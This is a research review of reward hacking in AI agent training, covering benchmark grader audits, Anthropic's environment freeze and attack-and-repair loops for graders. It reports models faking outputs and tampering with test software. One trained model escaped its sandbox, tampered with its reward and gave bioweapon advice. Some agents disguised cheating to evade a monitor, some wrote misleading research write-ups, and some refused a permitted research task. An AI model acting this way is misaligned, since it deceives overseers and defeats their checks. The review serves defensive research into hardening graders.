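Terminal Wrench is a public dataset of command-line environments in which models have managed to cheat. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the dataset's creators gave tasks from five collections to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with instructions to pass the grader without doing the work. The models couldn't see the grader's code. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, a model judge classified 75% as cheating, which gave 3,632 examples. The team checked the first 49 affected environments by hand and found no false alarms. Some attempts faked the output the grader looked for, and others tampered with the software around it. Many environments allowed several unrelated kinds of cheating.

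Each account of the dataset has given a different number of hackable environments. The first, in April 2026, gave 331, and Zhong and colleagues gave 323 in June. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave 409 in October. That paper is mainly about using weaker models to repair graders.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attacked | 1,968 | 1,860 |
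| Hackable environments | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| From SETA, a set of generated tasks | 238 | 238 |
| From Terminal-Bench and related sets | 85 | 171 |
| Within Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 13 | 47 |

All three accounts report the same 3,632 examples, so the increase didn't come from new attacks. The entire difference between June and October comes from Terminal-Bench and related benchmarks, which share some tasks. Zeng and colleagues give no reason for it. The team may have changed how it counts a task that appears in more than one collection, but counting duplicates more loosely should have raised the number of tasks attacked, and that number fell. Until someone explains the change, the audit supports a range of 16% to 22% overall. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 the range is 15% to 53%, which is too wide to be much use.

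### Faults that human checkers missed

OpenAI has audited two benchmarks that people had prepared with care. According to Rajan, its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 hard tasks, at least 59.4% of which rejected correct solutions. In July it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor, were broken. The 59.4% figure doesn't generalize to all of SWE-bench Verified, because tasks that reject correct work look hard and are more likely to be in such a sample.

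*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much more thorough repair of SWE-Bench Pro. The original had 731 public tasks, each with a human-written specification. The team repaired 391 and removed 89, so 66% needed some change. The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|
| The grading software or container could decide the score | 247 |
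| The tests required something the instruction left out | 141 |
| The tests missed part of the work or checked incidental details | 34 |
| The instruction gave away the solution | 22 |
| The instruction contradicted the tests | 15 |
| Other | 21 |

Many of these changes were small, such as running only the relevant tests so that the grader didn't crash, and 15 of the "other" edits fixed no fault, so the 66% is an upper estimate of the share of tasks that could give a wrong score. Most of the faults penalised good work. Only the missing tests and leaked solutions, which affected 56 tasks in total, made tasks too easy to pass.

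Models found many of the faults, and people decided which were real. One agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 then attempted every task, and a model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first check had not flagged. Dan and colleagues conclude that some faults appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. A developer can get this kind of evidence by having the agent it is training attempt the tasks.

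Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the flagged tasks, or about two hours for each. At the $150 an hour in Foody's example, that comes to roughly $60,000. The engineers dismissed the flags on 45 tasks, most often because the instruction didn't actually leak the solution. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended this kind of blind solve.

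The 642 remaining tasks were still easy to cheat. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 try to cheat on 100 of them, once without seeing the tests and once with them, and confirmed that a wrong patch passed on 23. On another 35, a patch passed but the checks couldn't establish whether it was wrong. Dan and colleagues' audits had been better suited to finding tests that reject good work, because they studied failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes never appears among those. The engineers also didn't write new tests, so when they found that tests were too weak, they nearly always removed the task.

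Rajan's attacks succeeded less often on other benchmarks. Sonnet 5.5 could cheat on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another software benchmark, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, and 1 of 67 in a version of Terminal-Bench for scientific work. Rajan found more faults in the scientific tasks by corrupting the reference solutions' outputs in known ways and feeding them to the graders. Of 40 graders, 5 accepted results that were clearly wrong.

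Leading models rarely pass these benchmarks with wrong work when nobody has told them to cheat. Of 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard, Rajan confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. This is a minimum, because Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. TestJack, an audit by another team, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, using different models and a different rule for what counts as wrong. Published fault rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule behind them.

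Community review, like expert review, can miss weaknesses that let wrong work pass. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 were revised after a community review. Rajan found four results wrongly marked as passes on the previous version's leaderboard, and the revision fixed none of the weaknesses behind them.

### Anthropic's production environments

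The best evidence from a frontier developer's own training comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company published it on 31 August, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments before resuming training.

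By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each flag, and staff could not keep up with the faults. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

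In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and every environment and reward now has to meet a common specification. The teams that owned the environments used the time to test and fix them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each one had to be repaired and recertified before it could return to training.

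The 10% covers more kinds of fault than Rajan's rates do, but only faults that Anthropic's checks could find. Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer, and the company is tightening its rules for dismissing a flag. After the summer's incidents, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a classifier that watches for attempts to escape the sandbox. At the end of August, some of those environments were still waiting for manual review. The post doesn't say whether people, models or outside vendors built the faulty environments, but the faults occurred even though Anthropic had its own frontier models throughout.

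Other developers take similar precautions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes removing leaked solutions before an agent starts, blocking the agent from fetching them, and screening finished attempts with fixed rules and a model judge. The developers keep attempts with confirmed cheating out of the training data.

Anthropic also tested how bad graders can affect a model's behavior. It trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real environments that had led to reward hacking in an earlier run or were found to be hackable on review. The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to achieve that. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the security simulations, it behaved worse than the same model before this training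 and worse than several public Claude models.

All 80 environments were faulty, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a normal mix, where perhaps a tenth have problems. It still matters when weighing the savings from cheap tasks against their risks. A worthless task only wastes computing, but a hackable one can also teach the model behaviour that carries over to other work, and the developer may have to discard days of training to remove it.

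### Which builders make sounder graders

This evidence doesn't show whether people, weaker models or frontier models make sounder graders, because nobody has compared them fairly. People had checked SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, yet both had faults in a large share of their tasks. Sonnet 4's repair tests were wrong more often than right. But most of the benchmark tests came from working software projects whose maintainers had already run them on correct code, while Sonnet 4 had to write a test to block one particular attack. No person or stronger model tried to write tests for the same attacks.

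Rajan's three sets of training data don't settle it either. Wrong fixes were more common in SWE-smith's data, where scripts and models planted the bugs, than in NVIDIA's, which came from mined tasks. But SWE-smith's tests came from the original projects, different agents made the attempts in each set, and the reviews followed different rules.

A fair comparison would have several builders write graders for the same tasks, with the same time and the same chance to run their code. The same strong attackers would then try to cheat every grader. Each grader would also have to mark a varied set of correct solutions, because a grader that rejects everything can't be cheated. Model fees would be small, since Rajan's Sonnet 5.5 attacks and the checks on the 49 SWE-bench tasks cost $14.36. Paying people would cost about $74,000 for 49 tasks if each grader took ten hours at $150 an hour.

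## Whether weaker models can protect graders against stronger ones

A developer that can't get a frontier model to attack its graders could give the job to a weaker model. The weaker model might miss faults the agent later finds, since Rajan found that a better attacker exposed more than twice as many hackable tasks. Zeng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by having small models repair graders, then telling three stronger models to cheat the repaired graders. The repairs stopped most of the cheating when the stronger models couldn't see the grader's code, but much less of it when they could.

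### Separation, attack and repair

In many environments the grader runs on the same machine the agent has been using, so the agent can tamper with the programs the grader relies on. Zeng and colleagues first move grading to a clean sandbox, a step that takes very little judgement. A script runs the reference solution in a throwaway container, records which files the solution changes, and uses them to draw up a generous list of files the grader might need. Only the listed files are then copied from the agent's machine to the sandbox, where the tests run.

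A cycle of attack and repair follows. For most of the experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, was both the attacker and the repairer. The attacker reads the grader's code and gets three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. If an attempt succeeds, the repairer studies the attack, the reference solution and a sample of other correct solutions, and can then change the tests, the environment or the list of files that cross over.

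A repair has to pass three checks. A reviewing model looks for requirements that the repair has removed or weakened. Software replays the stored correct solutions, all of which must still pass. A solver that has seen neither the grader nor the reference solution has to complete the task honestly. If a check fails, the repairer receives the reason and gets up to three more tries. The attacker then targets the repaired grader, and the cycle runs for up to 15 rounds or until the attacker stops finding exploits.

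One task, fixing a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why the cycle repeats. At first the grader received the agent's whole working directory, so an agent could replace the real tests with its own. The repairer limited the transfer to the one file that needed fixing. Luna then tampered with a library function that the grader used to compare results, and later with that function's replacement. Later attacks made up answers for the known test cases or ended the tests early, and each led to another repair. Claude Opus 5 read the final grader's code and failed to cheat it in three attempts.

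### Results on three sets of tasks

Zeng and colleagues ran the main test on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. They repeated it on 155 tasks from SETA, a generated collection, and on 53 from KernelBench, where the task is to write faster programs for graphics processors. GPT-5.6 Terra replaced Luna as the repairer for KernelBench. The table gives the results for Opus 5, which made three attempts per task in each condition.

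| Share of Opus 5's attempts | Terminal Bench | SETA | KernelBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated the original grader | 69.9% | 90.1% | 93.1% |
| Cheated after separation alone | 30.1% | 62.8% | 3.1% |
| Cheated after repair | 12.1% | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| Cheated after repair, with the grader's code to read | 63.1% | 74.2% | 81.1% |
| Passed honestly, original grader | 93.1% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Passed honestly, after repair | 91.2% | 90.3% | 98.1% |

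On Terminal Bench, separation alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement against an attacker that couldn't see the grader, and a developer can do this without a capable model. Luna's repairs then removed more than half of the remaining cheating, and lowered the success rate of honest attempts by only about three percentage points compared with separation alone. The other two attackers, Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were less successful than Opus 5, cheating in 7.8% and 8.2% of attempts after repair.

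After the repairs, Opus 5's successes were all on 18 of the 102 tasks, where it cheated in about two-thirds of its attempts. The graders for the other 84 tasks withstood three attempts each by an attacker without the code.

SETA is the closest of the three to the material developers generate for training, and it has the worst result. More than a third of Opus 5's attempts still cheated the repaired graders, and Gemini's rate of honest passes fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. The repairer had more to fix in these tasks because their checks were shallow, and some accepted invented reports or recovered files that contained only the expected marker.

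### What each step contributes

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time on the Terminal Bench tasks.

| Version | Opus 5 cheated | Opus 5 cheated, reading the grader | Opus 5 passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Luna can't read the grader | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Repairer can't change the file list | 24.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
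| No separation | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| No fresh honest attempt | 9.8% | 73.2% | 91.5% |
| No checks on repairs | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

When Luna couldn't read the grader's code, its rounds of attack and repair achieved little more than separation had. Access to the code made up for much of Luna's lack of ability, just as a builder that knows the answer can set a task it couldn't solve. Any developer can give its attacker this advantage, because the developer owns the grader.

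Removing every check on repairs made the graders harder to cheat, but it also made them reject about 20 percentage points more of Opus 5's honest work. An agent trained with these graders would get no reward for many correct solutions.

Dropping only the fresh honest attempt made almost no difference to honest passes, probably because the stored solutions were varied enough to catch most bad repairs. But on a task to build an image classifier, one repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions and failed a new correct one, because a file the new solution needed was no longer on the list.

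Checking repairs against less varied solutions can do much more damage. In the June 2026 forerunner of this study, Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to repair KernelBench's shared grader and checked the repairs only against the reference solution. The final version stopped every attack by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but it also rejected all their honest programs because the repairs had blocked a standard way of submitting code that the reference solution didn't use. Flash relaxed the grader after seeing those failures. The pass rate for honest programs returned to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Opus, and the attacks still failed.

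More rounds help, though the benefit soon shrinks. When Opus 5 couldn't read the grader's code, its success rate at cheating fell to 18.3% after two rounds and 13.1% after five, but the next ten rounds lowered it by only one more percentage point. A developer probably can't get close to zero just by running the same weak attacker for longer. When Opus 5 could read the code, its success rate was still falling slowly, from 67.0% after ten rounds to 63.1% after fifteen.

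Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 attacks in advance and repairing each grader once, with the same checks. Opus 5 still cheated in 24.5% of attempts, or 83.3% when it could read the grader. The single repair cost about a sixth as much as the full procedure, so the full procedure's advantage may come partly from spending more.

### Which attacker resembles an agent in training

Even after 15 rounds, Opus 5 found a way to cheat on 73 of the 102 tasks when it could read the grader, so most of the repaired graders still had at least one fault that Luna had missed or failed to fix. In one KernelBench task, the cycle had stopped because Terra's last three attacks failed, but Opus 5 still distorted the speed measurement.

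Zhong and colleagues argue that an agent in training is closer to the attacker without the code, since it sees the instruction and its working environment but not the grader. That would make 12.1% the more relevant figure for Terminal Bench. This figure could be too high, because the attackers were told to cheat and an agent in training normally isn't.

However, some models cheat without being told to. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* describes planting a folder with the solution and tests in each of 89 environments. With no instruction about cheating, Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of its runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%.

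The newest models seem less inclined to cheat. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined passing attempts on the original SWE-Bench Pro. Among the tasks used to compare the models, they confirmed cheating on 68% of those Sol passed and none of those GPT-6 Astra passed. The rate was 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. The test setups may have differed in whether agents could access the repositories' history or the internet, which would affect these rates.

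Good habits at the start of training may not last if cheating is rewarded. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training batches of 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts per batch. Suppose a repaired grader has a fault that an agent exploits in one attempt out of 100. Three test attempts would miss it 97% of the time. In a training run with 64 attempts at the task, there is a 47% chance that at least one exploits it, and over five such runs the chance is 96%. If the other 63 attempts fail, the one that cheated gets an advantage of about +7.9 under GRPO, so only the cheating attempt would be reinforced.

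The agent also learns something about the grader's code from reward, even if it never reads the code. When a trick works on one task, the agent becomes more likely to use it on others with similar graders. The code itself may also leak. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model with reinforcement learning, lists feedback messages, error messages, metadata and mounted files among the channels through which answers or other protected information reached the agent.

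An agent in training therefore starts like the attacker that can't see the grader and gradually gains some of the other attacker's advantages. Neither 12.1% nor 63.1% predicts how often it would cheat. Zeng and colleagues trained no model on the repaired tasks, so their experiment can't show how many of the remaining faults an agent would find during training.

### Repairing graders while the agent trains

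In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model while repairing its graders. The model made about 41,000 attempts at 256 coding tasks, whose graders had eight families of weakness. It had previously been trained to imitate 3,000 examples of cheating and 8,000 honest ones, which made it unusually prone to cheat. Without repairs, about two-thirds of its attempts were cheating by the end of training.

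In Lu and colleagues' method, software checks passing attempts for signs of cheating, such as changes to the tests or reads of files the solution shouldn't need. A flagged attempt keeps its reward, but a 32-billion-parameter model repairs the grader for later attempts. The repair takes effect only if it leaves the instruction unchanged, blocks the cheat and still accepts known correct solutions. They chose not to penalise cheating because a penalty can teach an agent to hide it. When they instead penalised attempts that a monitoring model flagged, the agent began to describe its cheating as routine engineering, and the monitor missed nearly all of it.

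| When the graders were repaired | Tasks repaired | Cheating, average over training | New tasks solved honestly within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Before training, one at a time | 9 | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Before training, copied to similar tasks | 192 | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| During training, copied to similar tasks | 256 | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Repairing graders one at a time before training didn't help, because the repairer fixed so few. Copying the successful repairs to tasks with similar graders prevented cheating about as well as repairing graders during training, even though a quarter of the tasks remained exposed. Repair during training led to more honest solutions on new tasks, but the five-point difference could be chance, since there were 120 test tasks and apparently one run per method.

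Early repair matters because cheating is hard to undo once learned. Lu and colleagues also began repairing graders halfway through a run in which the learner was already cheating heavily. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but after training the learner still cheated in 85.7% of its attempts at new tasks with unrepaired graders.

The repairer was eight times the size of the learner, so this isn't a case of a weaker model protecting a grader from a stronger one. But repairing during training makes a weaker model's job easier, because the agent supplies the attacks and the repairer only has to understand and block them. *Avalon-M1* likewise reports that many faults first showed up in the agent's attempts, not in code review. It also reports that blocking one route often moved the cheating to another, such as from the repository's history to the internet.

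This approach depends on noticing the cheating. Lu and colleagues' ordinary checks missed a formula that gave the right answers for the two or three cases in the tests but was wrong in general. The researchers caught such formulas by running the agent's different solutions on extra inputs and looking for disagreements. Repairs based on those disagreements cut cheating on 32 tasks with very few tests from 22.3% to 2.1%.

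### Tasks the repairer can't solve

Zeng and colleagues' main test used tasks that Luna could both solve and cheat on. A developer training a frontier agent most wants tasks that Luna can't solve. On those tasks, the procedure loses one of its main checks, because no fresh honest attempt by Luna would succeed. There would probably be fewer stored solutions too, since many in the experiment came from weaker models. The repairer might have only the reference solution to work from, which led Flash to block honest programs on KernelBench.

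The agent in training could fill this gap, as long as it sometimes solves the task honestly. Its correct solutions would be more varied than a single reference, and the developer can collect them without asking the agent to help with the repair. Someone still has to confirm that the agent didn't cheat to produce them. A skilled person could also write several solutions, but that would cost much more.

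The requirement that Luna be able to cheat each task excludes graders whose only faults are too subtle for Luna to find. On such a grader, the cycle would probably end quickly and leave those faults in place. Zeng and colleagues didn't measure how well stronger models cheat the graders that Luna couldn't, so we don't know how often this happens.

The measurements have weaknesses too. Sol judged whether passing attacks, including its own, were real cheating, although Luna and Terra made the repairs. No judge checked the honest attempts, so if a model cheated when told to work honestly, the attempt counted as an honest pass.

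### Frontier models and people as repairers

Nobody seems to have compared how well weaker models, frontier models and people repair the same graders at equal cost. Zeng and colleagues didn't run their procedure with Sol or Opus 5 in place of Luna, so their results can't show how much better a frontier model would do.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also attacked and repaired benchmarks repeatedly, using coding agents. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, the share of tasks their system could hack fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. The result supports repeating the cycle, but the experiment didn't pit a weak repairer against a stronger attacker.

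The closest comparison between human and automatic repairs covers a single task. Luo and colleagues repaired one SWE-Bench Pro environment twice, once by hand and once automatically, because agents could copy the fix from the repository's history. Both repairs put the fix out of reach, and agents then solved the task honestly. Another repair blocked the route to a hidden test used in a recorded attack but left a readable copy elsewhere, which an agent found in one of seven new attempts. Replaying the recorded attack wouldn't have exposed that mistake, whether a person or a model had made the repair.

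Weaker models have a cost advantage. Luna's work on Terminal Bench cost about $1.45 per task, excluding some of the reviewing and judging. At $150 an hour, that buys 35 seconds of a person's time. The engineers' repair of SWE-Bench Pro cost roughly $300 per flagged task, though it dealt mainly with tests that rejected good work. A developer could run Luna's procedure on every task and still afford to have people examine the graders that the agent successfully cheats.

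It could also use a stronger repairer than Luna without a frontier model's help, since the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro outscores both Sol and Opus 5 on Raschka's index. But Kimi's repairs would have to withstand an agent stronger than both Sol and Opus 5. Anthropic, which can use its own frontier models, wrote in its September 2026 assessment of its security incidents that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

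## Research tasks and other work without a simple check

Most experiments on builders and graders use software tasks, where running the code settles most questions within minutes. Developers also want agents that can do research, where a result may take days to establish and people may disagree about its value. The findings from software should apply best to research tasks that are graded mostly by measurement.

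### How research environments are made

The simplest research environment gives the agent a training script and a number to improve, so a builder who already has a working script has little to invent. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, an independent project, defines each task in a short file that specifies which code to edit, how to run the experiment and how to calculate the score. In its main task, the agent rewrites a script that trains a language model, and the score depends on how well that model predicts unseen text.

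The grader checks the final number but not how the agent reached it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 12 machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. The task in one contest was to find the words in a tweet that carry its sentiment. The agent copied the contest's scoring formula into its program and picked the word that the formula rated closest to the whole tweet, without using any machine learning.

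Differences in running time also bias the training toward fast approaches. If the trainer updates the agent as attempts finish, a one-minute program counts about 60 times as much as a one-hour program that the agent chooses equally often, because it finishes about 60 times as many attempts in the same period. On one task the agent settled on a method that ran in under a second, although slower ones scored slightly higher. Yang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each update by the attempt's duration.

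They also used a very weak model inside the grader. A frozen copy of the 3-billion-parameter model added print statements to each program to show whether it had reached milestones such as loading the data or training a model. A failed program scored −10 plus 0.1 for each of up to seven milestones, while a valid submission usually scored between −1 and 1, so the agent could gain very little by faking milestones.

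In kernel optimisation, the agent speeds up a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The grader compares the new program's output with the original's on sample inputs and times both. It doesn't test other inputs and can't detect whether the agent has tampered with the timing. However, repairs by weaker models stopped Opus 5 from cheating on KernelBench when Opus 5 couldn't read the grader.

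In other environments, the agent has to reproduce published research. *ResearchGym* (2026) withholds a paper's core method but keeps the original evaluation scripts, so the builder knows that a solution exists without having to find it. An agent running GPT-5 beat the provided baselines in only one of 15 runs. The scripts measure performance but not whether the agent understands why its method works.

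Grading a reproduction of a paper's whole argument usually takes a rubric. According to Scale's *OpenAI’s PaperBench*, OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to write rubrics by hand, with 8,316 gradable outcomes for 20 papers. Such a rubric can cover the code, whether it runs and whether the results match, but it misses flaws its writers didn't anticipate. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 93 reproduction tasks from 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the results. Agents often built plausible models but failed to validate them.

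For open questions, the grader is often an expert. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Someone who has worked on a question for months can notice faults that no rubric lists, but can't read the thousands of attempts that training produces. Rubrics make grading more manageable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used rubrics to score models on Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects, which they found more work than running a standard benchmark. The best models averaged 65%.

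### A hidden method as the target

A task can require a new idea and still be graded with a number. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a task of this kind that Epoch AI based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours, with no internet access, and had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing baseline.

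SDPO's own result served as the hidden reference. The score was the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent achieved:

share = (agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 53.5 would get 35% for closing that share of the gap. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and some of its gain came from outside the scope of the task. After adjusting for both, Epoch AI credited it with 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

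The builder of a task like this doesn't need to be able to invent SDPO, because the paper supplies the answer. But the agent must not have seen that answer, and such answers don't stay unseen for long. Before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, new models came out that had apparently memorised the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it never mentioned, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Even so, no model matched SDPO's result, including Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. A frontier developer could keep the answers hidden by using training methods from its own unpublished research, which outside builders don't have.

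Computing costs are harder to avoid. A single GRPO group of eight attempts, at 3,000 GPU-hours each, would cost about $48,000 if a GPU costs $2 an hour. OpenRSI, a project that turns open model-development work into environments with fixed graders, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 GPU-hours per run. A developer can't run 64 attempts at each task of this size to estimate a pass rate of 2%. The developer would have to train on much smaller versions and hope that the skills carry over.

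### Why a written report makes a poor grader

When Sol and Fable 5 struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best results. This can make a useless method look good by chance. In the example with a baseline of 50, if the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will average about 53, which would count as 30% of SDPO's gain.

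The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described their methods in detail, even though the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work those methods built on. Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out the facts that mattered.

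A judge that looked only for false statements in these reports would therefore have found few problems. If it rewarded the attempts, training would teach the agent to write misleading reports. The grader needs the code and the full record of experiments, and it should rerun the submitted method several times. A fairly weak model could carry out that execution check, but deciding whether the method is new requires a person or model that knows the earlier research.

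*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a stricter arrangement on eight AI research tasks. The model under test proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them and withholds the final test scores. An auditor based on Claude Opus 5.5 then reads the full record for signs of cheating, and a person confirms each suspicion. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build, and people and models tried to break it. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the newest models.

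When it had a reliable score to work from, Opus 5.5 outperformed the best of at least two human experts per task, reaching comparable results with less than half the computation. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify, so the result may not extend to other research. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, so a developer may face refusals even when it only wants to measure how hard a research task is.

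### Rubrics written by models and by experts

A rubric turns a judgement into a list of criteria that a model can apply one at a time. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, and the judging model sets v_k to 1 if the work meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

score = Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k

Experts' rubrics are expensive, so *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write rubrics instead. The researchers scored eight models' answers to professional, consumer and health questions, using both existing expert rubrics and model-written ones. The table shows how similarly the two kinds of rubric ranked the answers, averaged over four sets of questions. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

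| Rubric writer | Rank correlation with experts' rubrics |
|---|---|
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model, question only | 0.17 |
| Trained 30-billion-parameter model, question only | 0.25 |
| The same 30-billion-parameter model, with example answers and reference material | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.1 as an agent, choosing its own method | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1, a single draft | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1, full Rubricon procedure | 0.43 |

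The Rubricon procedure drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then generates poor answers that the rubric might miss and adds criteria to catch their faults. Finally, it removes any criterion that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one, or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

Even the best method agreed only moderately with the experts. The procedure seems to matter at least as much as the writer, since GPT-5.1 as a free agent did barely better than a far smaller trained model given the same material. But Tkachenko and colleagues didn't run their procedure with a weaker or stronger writer, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. Some of the eight models were newer than GPT-5.1, which suggests that a slightly outdated writer can still tell better answers from worse ones. For two of the four sets,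 the writer also had worked reasoning or sample answers from experts.

Generated rubrics can still be useful in training. Tkachenko and colleagues used them to train a 9-billion-parameter model on health questions, and its score on physicians' criteria rose by about a fifth. They didn't train a second copy on the physicians' own rubrics, so it is unknown how much more those would have raised the score. They recommend that experts review every generated rubric.

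Reading a rubric may not reveal what is wrong with it. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts scored rubrics for agent tasks on three qualities. Generated rubrics received 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and expert-designed ones received 4.4 to 4.6. The generated rubrics mainly missed unusual cases, such as how an agent should handle a CAPTCHA. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that models captured the general intent of experts' rubrics but not the finer criteria.

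Those omissions can reverse a verdict. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had a model write rubrics for judging sections of research papers, and the first rubrics scored a model's writing above the experts' originals. The rubrics listed everything the paper contained, so sections that crammed in the whole paper scored higher than sections whose authors had left things out on purpose. The rubric-writing instructions were then revised against a small set of human examples, and by the fourth round the experts' originals scored higher. An expert's examples may therefore be enough to correct many rubrics at once.

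### Generating research tasks

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a mostly automated way to make research tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro found figures showing results in 100 papers and blanked them out, which produced 310 tasks. People inspected every task and removed the poor ones. The agent gets the rest of the paper, 60 minutes and a seventh of a GPU, and has to recreate the missing figure by running a scaled-down version of the experiment.

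Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric tests the paper's claim instead of details such as the range of the axes. GPT-5.5 then spends up to ten minutes examining the agent's code, the record of its work and the original figure. The agent never sees the rubric.

To test this judge, Falck and colleagues asked researchers with completed or ongoing PhDs to rank the same attempts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.19 between the judge and the researchers, 0.30 between two researchers, and 0.66 between two runs of the judge. The judge therefore agrees with itself much more than with experts, and an agent can learn to exploit its consistent mistakes during training. Agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks, because the study picked tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed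 most.

Training on these tasks still seems to have helped. After training on 242 of them, a 27-billion-parameter model that used GPT-5.5 as a coding tool outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from scientific fields it hadn't trained on. Researchers preferred its work to that of both other models in 29 of 41 cases, although the judge had already found a large advantage in these cases. The model that made the tasks was well behind the frontier by August 2026, but the rubric writer, judge and coding tool were much stronger, and nobody has repeated the experiment with weaker ones.

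### Choosing what to study

People still made the important choices in NVIDIA's star-counting case. The user asked Codex, running GPT-5.5, to copy the design of an existing environment about clicking circles. The new environment draws coloured stars on canvases of different sizes, and the task is to count the stars of each colour. The program that draws the stars has the correct counts, so the grader only has to compare numbers.

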